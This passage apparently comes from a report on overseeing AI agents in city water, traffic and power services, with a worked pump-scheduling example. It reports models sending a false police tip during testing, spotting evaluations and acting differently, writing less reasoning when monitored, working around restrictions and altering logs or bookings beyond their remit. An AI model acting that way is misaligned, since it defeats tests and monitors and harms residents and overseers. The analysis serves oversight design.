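Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the city's police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). No detective spent time on the tip because the police website had marked it as spam, and this ordinary filter did more to prevent harm than anything at the company that ran the test.

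The company then shut down the process that had sent the tip, added a check for future tests and turned off internet access for internal testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company is also changing how it trains its models. The company deserves some credit for publishing the cases, which Robodebt's officials would not have done. But the people who received the messages had no part in the test and couldn't have complained about it, because they didn't know an AI had written to them.

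### Recognizing a test

Engineers test a pump controller by feeding it false readings. The controller can't distinguish these from real ones, so it responds the same way to both. Older software behaved differently under test only if somebody had programmed it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

AI models can now work out that they may be in a test. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI test before its launch, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

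A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures on how often models do act on it. The company's reviewers found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A buyer would most want to know this, since a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that hides a dangerous habit.

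Suppose an AI operator does something dangerous once in every 1,000 real situations. If a city runs 1,000 realistic tests and the AI can't tell them from real situations, the city has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one dangerous action. If the AI recognizes 960 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 40 can reveal anything, and the chance drops to 4 percent. The test report would look nearly spotless in both cases, so the city couldn't rely on it to tell them apart.

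The opposite mistake, treating real people as simulated ones, may be worse for a city. Mythos 5 made this mistake. An AI operator that has practiced for months on a digital twin with the same screens and valve numbers as the real system will have good reason to wonder which one it is looking at. Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what the AI can do, so that a wrong guess does less harm.

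### Watching what the AI does

If tests before installation are less reliable, operators must rely more on monitoring during use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where monitoring matters most.

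A model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what it is planning. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute ones. A model that can reason this much without writing can also plan a fairly complicated action that never appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

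Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring still caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI continues to recommend monitoring, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

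A city can use separate meters to check an AI operator's actions without reading anything the AI has written, because those actions affect water, traffic or electricity. A software company often can't do this. If the log shows that a pump ran for two hours and the electricity meter shows that it didn't, staff can tell that something is wrong without understanding the AI's reasoning.

### Old lessons, new systems

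The table shows how present AI changes each historical lesson. "Stronger" means a city has more reason to follow the lesson than it had with older software.

| Lesson from the historical cases | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can follow a bad rule without noticing | Weaker | AI can question or refuse an instruction, though not reliably |
| Slow computers make data arrive too late | Weaker | Calculation now takes seconds, but someone still has to install the sensors and send the readings |
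| People slant the figures that others judge them by | Slightly weaker | AI can compare many more records, but can't see capacity that nobody has ever used |
| Officials must settle disagreements about the goal | Unchanged | Understanding what people want doesn't reconcile people who want different things |
| A service needs a simple local fallback | Unchanged | A float valve works the same way whatever software has failed |
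| A named official must be able to correct the system | Unchanged | An AI can apologize, but it can't lose an election or pay compensation |
| A proxy measure can defeat the real goal | Stronger | The AI may look for shortcuts to the target, including ones its designers didn't imagine |
| Someone independent must check the data | Stronger | The check must now be independent of the AI as well as of staff and contractors |
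| A safeguard fails if it relies on good behavior | Stronger | Agents sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task |
| A system needs realistic tests before it takes control | Stronger | The AI may recognize the test, so good results prove less |
| Staff must be able to notice a bad action in time | Stronger | AI can act quickly and leave less readable reasoning behind |

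## Overseeing an AI that runs a city service: present rules and a worked example

A city that wants to apply these lessons can find plenty of official advice but little binding law. The main guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for AI in infrastructure don't apply until December 2027, and they may not cover an AI whose only purpose is to save money.

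### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up data. They also advise utilities to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can grow before staff notice it. They recommend that any process using AI be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies state in a disclaimer that the guidance is not compulsory.

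On May 1, 2026, ASD's ACSC, CISA and four other agencies published stricter advice on AI agents. They said organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Their guidance mainly covers office networks and refers readers to the December document for operational technology. Both documents apply to an agent that schedules pumps, because it plans like office software but controls physical equipment.

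It can be hard to tell which tasks are low-risk. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Even booking a gym class was risky because the assistant could alter other people's bookings. The risk of letting an agent run a pump also depends on what the agent can access.

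Voluntary advice can become binding through contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), expects that the May guidance may influence what the US government requires of its AI suppliers. State law is limited. A law Montana passed in 2025 requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, but they can write it after the system is already running.

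### What the European Union will require

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes AI that serves as a "safety component" in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses are considered high-risk because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale (*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ai-act-law.eu).

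Under the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act's preamble calls for built-in limits that the system can't override, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces both the "safe state" wording and the preamble.

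These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for infrastructure to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A city that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

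It isn't clear whether a pump scheduler counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A scheduler's purpose is to save electricity, so it fails the first test, but it could meet the second because a bad schedule could leave hydrants without water.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) would probably exclude it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) interprets them as excluding systems that optimize performance, efficiency or cost and don't directly protect the infrastructure. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines to influence regulators. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can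 settle what the Act means.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples from the draft:

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analyzing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
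| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability | Forecasting demand; warning staff of a likely outage |

For traffic, the rules cover software that acts, such as by changing the lights itself, but not software that only advises. They probably wouldn't cover Boston's signal software if Boston were in Europe. The distinction is less clear for electricity. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not in another example, where staff check the anomalies. A grid company could reasonably describe the same product either way.

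The draft also covers an infrastructure system only if the organization using it is designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. McCann FitzGerald points out that the rules don't cover the same AI when anyone else uses it. A small town's waterworks may not be designated, although its residents depend on it just as much.

### Writing down the goal and the limits

Neither the guidance nor the Act sets out what a particular utility should do on a particular day. Suppose a city of about 100,000 people has ten water tanks like the one in the first section. Each has a surface area of 200 square meters, is filled by a pump that delivers 300 cubic meters an hour, and supplies a district that draws 100 cubic meters an hour. Electricity is expensive from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., so the utility wants an AI agent to fill the tanks beforehand and keep the pumps off during those hours.

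The written specification could be this short:

- Goal: spend as little as possible on electricity for the ten pumps.
- Level: keep every tank between 3 and 5 meters.
- Wear: start each pump no more than six times a day.
- Freshness: let each tank fall to 3.5 meters at least once a day, so that water doesn't stand too long.
- Permitted actions: set start and stop times for the ten pumps over the next 24 hours, and nothing else.

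The last line lists permitted actions instead of prohibited ones, to avoid a gap like the one that led to Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The agent has no access to the valves, the chemical doses or the sensor settings.

A simple controller at each tank enforces the level limits whatever the agent orders, starting the pump at 3 meters and stopping it at 5. The train at Fremont had no such limit. The controller also keeps the utility close to the agencies' advice, because the language model chooses when to pump but doesn't decide how much water is safe.

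The 3-meter limit comes from the fire brigade's needs. At that level the tank holds 3 × 200 = 600 cubic meters. If firefighters use 200 cubic meters an hour while the district keeps using 100, the water lasts two hours with the pump broken. For a three-hour fire, the limit would have to be 4.5 meters. The tank would then have only half a meter of water above the limit, enough to switch off the pump for one hour in the expensive period instead of four.

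Engineers can calculate these figures, but the council should decide, with advice from the fire chief, whether to plan for a two-hour or a three-hour fire. In New York and Boston, much of the anger was about choices like this that were built into a formula.

### Checking the sensors

Each tank needs a second gauge that is of a different type and that the agent can't adjust. The controller starts the pump when either gauge shows 3 meters or less and stops it when either shows 5 or more. If one gauge sticks at 4 meters, the controller can still run the pump correctly from the other. When the two readings differ by more than 20 centimeters, the controller stops accepting the agent's commands and alerts the control room.

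The electricity meter provides a third check because it shows whether the pumps ran. Once a week, a worker with nothing to gain from a good result also measures one tank by hand.

There also has to be a rule for late data, which were Cybersyn's weakness. If the agent's newest reading is more than ten minutes old, the controller goes back to its own rule and a bell rings in the control room. In the worst case, a fire with the pump off, the tank's level falls by 1.5 meters an hour, so a ten-minute-old reading is wrong by at most 25 centimeters.

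A separate timer also returns the pump to the controller's own rule if the agent sends nothing for two minutes. The Ohio control room had no such timer in 2003.

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. This design is enough while the agent only gives advice. Once the agent acts, the utility must open a channel into the control network to carry its orders. The channel should accept only start and stop times, which also limits what an attacker could do with it.

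### Moving from advice to action

For the first three months, the agent posts a schedule each morning and staff enter the parts they accept. For the next three months, the schedule takes effect at noon unless staff cancel it. After that, the agent acts alone, starting with two tanks whose districts can get water from elsewhere. The inquiry into London's ambulance service recommended a similar gradual introduction.

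ASD's ACSC calls this graduated autonomy and advises using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's powers. In the example, the utility's director signs each move up a step and attaches the results. A shortage of staff time isn't a sufficient reason to move up, though it was part of the reason Switzerland's grid company gave control to its software.

Even if the agent produces 91 daily schedules without a bad one, its true rate of bad schedules could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, or about one a month. The utility would need roughly eight years of daily schedules without a bad one to lower that maximum to one in a thousand. It can't wait that long, so it has to set the limits assuming that the agent will eventually produce a bad schedule.

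The trial should therefore include difficult days. Engineers can replay a heat wave, a burst main and a large fire on a simulator, and include some deliberately bad schedules for staff to catch. If the vendor replaces the agent's model, the agent goes back to only giving advice until it passes the trial again, because the earlier results came from a different model.

### A stop command that reaches the queue

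At 11 p.m. a water main bursts near the fourth pump. Control room staff stop the agent, close off the main and send a crew to repair it. But the agent has already sent that day's schedule to the controllers, and the schedule starts the fourth pump at 2 a.m. The tank level is 4 meters, which is within its limits, so the controller does not block the order. The pump starts and pushes water into the pipe that the crew has just opened.

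Stopping the agent's program did not cancel the orders it had already given. Gleb Tsipursky makes this point in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026). He discusses Charlotte Water, which responded to employees' worries about AI by involving them in writing its rules, and argues that the next test of those rules should be operational.

A proper stop command would work in this order:

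1. Each controller refuses all new orders from the agent.
2. Each controller deletes every waiting order that came from the agent.
3. Any other program or secondary agent that the agent has called on cancels its work too.
4. The controllers return to their own rule.
5. The control room screen lists what the command canceled and anything it could not reach.

The second step is possible only if every order is labeled as coming from the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving AI a separate identity in the logs, and that identity can also serve as the label. Orders should also expire after an hour unless the agent renews them, so that any order the command misses soon lapses. The repair crew should still padlock the pump's power switch, because a padlock is more dependable than any software command.

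The fourth step defines the safe state. Stopping is often safe for a car, although Waymo's stalled cars blocked ambulances and fire engines. Stopping a water tank's pump is the wrong choice, because a tank standing at 3 meters will empty in six hours if the pump stays off. A stop button should therefore turn off the agent but leave the water supply running.

In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among the controls organizations may need. A utility also has to test these stop controls. Once a month, staff can put a harmless order in the queue, press stop and check that the order is no longer there.

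### Running the pumps by hand

If the controllers fail as well, people have to drive to the pump houses. A tank takes four hours to fall from 5 meters to 3 and two hours to fill again, so someone must turn each pump on once and off once every six hours. Ten pumps need 20 visits in that time, or one every 18 minutes. If a visit takes 20 minutes including travel, one person can't keep up, but two can.

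This gives the utility a minimum number of people to have on call at night. A utility that cuts its night crew to one person to save money has lost its manual fallback, even if it still has the written instructions.

Four times a year, staff should run the pumps for half a shift with the agent off. In one of those drills, the level screens should be off too, so that staff practice with a dipstick and a telephone. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to work without it. Bainbridge gave a similar warning in 1983. The two agencies suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, such as how a machine sounds or vibrates.

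### The log, the official and the complaints line

The log records every reading the agent received, every order it sent and every change that staff made. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In the agency's example, someone asks an agent that installs software updates to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

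A contract clause proposed for US federal purchases would require suppliers to keep relevant records for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, Crowell & Moring reports. That is far too short for a dispute with residents. Michigan's false fraud cases took nine years to reach a final settlement, so keeping records for ten years would be more sensible. One record per tank per minute, at a kilobyte each, would take up only about 5 gigabytes a year. An agent's written reasoning takes up much more space, but the utility could delete most of it sooner.

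One official is accountable for the agent. In the example, this is the director of water operations, whose name is on the utility's website. She can switch the agent off without asking the vendor, and she must explain any failure to the council in public. This role shouldn't go to the night-shift worker, who has no authority to change the schedule, or to the vendor, whom residents can't vote out.

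Residents who lose pressure call the utility, and a person answers. The agent can't close a complaint or change its record. If three calls come from one district within an hour, someone goes to check the tank, regardless of what the screens show. If the cause turns out to be a rule that affects other districts, the director has to tell the council and change the rule everywhere. Robodebt's officials didn't do this after they lost at the tribunal.

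### When to withdraw the agent

The utility should set the conditions for withdrawing the agent's control before the agent starts, when nobody yet has a success to defend. If data arrive late or gauges disagree, the agent is suspended until staff find the cause. If it tries even once to change a sensor, a log or its own permissions, it goes back to only giving advice, and the director reports the attempt to the council.

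The utility ends the project if the agent saves less in a year than its oversight costs, if staff fail two manual drills in a row, or if the vendor changes the model without notice or withholds records. The council can also end it by withdrawing its consent for any reason. The old controllers stay in place throughout, so the utility can end the project by pressing the stop button and leaving the agent off.

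### What the oversight costs

The following figures are invented but plausible for a utility of this size.

| Task | Earlier failure it guards against | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with the meters, ten minutes a day | Soviet factories' false reports | 61 |
| Measure one tank by hand each week | Chelyabinsk's unfinished apartments | 52 |
| Test the stop command each month | London's untested backup server | 12 |
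| Run the pumps by hand, four drills with three people | London's abandoned paper system | 48 |
| Review the results each quarter and publish them | Robodebt's unheeded warnings | 40 |
| Follow up about 100 complaints | Tribunal rulings that corrected one debt at a time | 25 |
| Total | | 238 |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $14,300 a year. Setup takes about 225 more hours, including 45 for staff to review schedules in the two trial periods, for a one-time cost of $13,500.

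Some managers will object that oversight on this scale cancels the benefit. Suppose the pumps use $600,000 of electricity a year and the agent saves 12 percent, or $72,000. Oversight then costs about a fifth of the saving. But an ordinary timer that rests the pumps every evening might save 7 percent, or $42,000, with almost no oversight. The agent saves only $30,000 more than the timer, and oversight costs nearly half of that, not counting the price of the software.

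The objection is therefore partly right, and some projects should fail this test. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise advise utilities to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. But most of the cost covers work a careful utility would do anyway, such as checking gauges and practicing manual control. Staff also don't approve each order once the agent acts alone. Spending an hour a day approving the schedule would add $21,900 a year and probably catch little that the limits don't.

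At a plant like Hwaseong's, where the AI recalculates every few minutes, it would be impractical for people to approve each decision. Most of the oversight would have to come from fixed minimum and maximum doses and a separate test of the treated water. These safeguards would need to be stricter than the limits on a pump, because a wrong dose can reach people's taps.

At a small utility, oversight can cost more than the agent saves. A town with one tank and 10,000 people might save $7,200 a year with the agent, or $4,200 with a timer. Oversight doesn't shrink in proportion to the town, because someone still has to read the log every day, test the stop command and hold the drills. Even with fewer gauge checks, smaller drills and fewer complaints, the work takes about 160 hours a year and costs $9,600, about three times the extra $3,000 the agent saves over the timer.

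That town should buy the timer. Several towns could lower the cost by sharing an engineer to read their logs and review the results, but each would still need its own people who can run its pumps. If a town can't afford to oversee an agent that acts, it can still use one that only gives advice. It shouldn't let an agent act with only the vendor overseeing it, because the vendor has an interest in reporting good results.

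### Where the rules leave gaps

None of these documents requires a utility to ask residents what the agent should aim for. CISA and ASD's ACSC list senior leaders, technical experts, cybersecurity teams and, where necessary, vendors as the people who should take part in governing AI. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, but it exempts critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). A pump schedule can still leave one district with less water for fires than another. The exemption may have seemed reasonable because pumps don't make decisions about individual people.

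A council could fill this gap by voting on the limits in public, with the cost of each one stated. If the saving falls in proportion to the hours the pumps can be off, planning for a three-hour fire instead of a two-hour one would cut the saving from $72,000 to $18,000. The extra hour of water would cost each resident 54 cents a year. Many people would pay that, and nobody would need to understand the software to have an opinion. Before the vote, residents should see figures like these for their own district, which Boston's parents did not get.

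Contracts are the other weak point. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that utilities ask vendors for details of any AI in a product, a list of its software components, and notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately. They also suggest that utilities limit the use of their data to train AI and control when AI features are switched off. These are good terms, but vendors don't have to accept them, and a small utility has little bargaining power.

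The contract in the pump example needs several more terms. The vendor must give notice before changing the model and let the utility test the new one. The utility owns the log, may publish any failure, and can stop using the agent without a penalty. The contract must also name who tests the specification and who pays if the agent floods a street, so that the two sides can't blame each other as they could in Michigan. San José, California, already has AI vendors fill in a fact sheet about their systems, so buyers at least get the same information in the same form.

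In Europe, a contract can also make up for the law's narrow scope. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities may use their procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing their designation to the vendor. A utility outside the Act's scope could similarly write the oversight duties into its own contract. It may have to, because the July amendment lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose. A vendor can describe its system as an energy optimizer, which may keep it out of the high-risk category even when the system controls the water that a fire brigade depends on.
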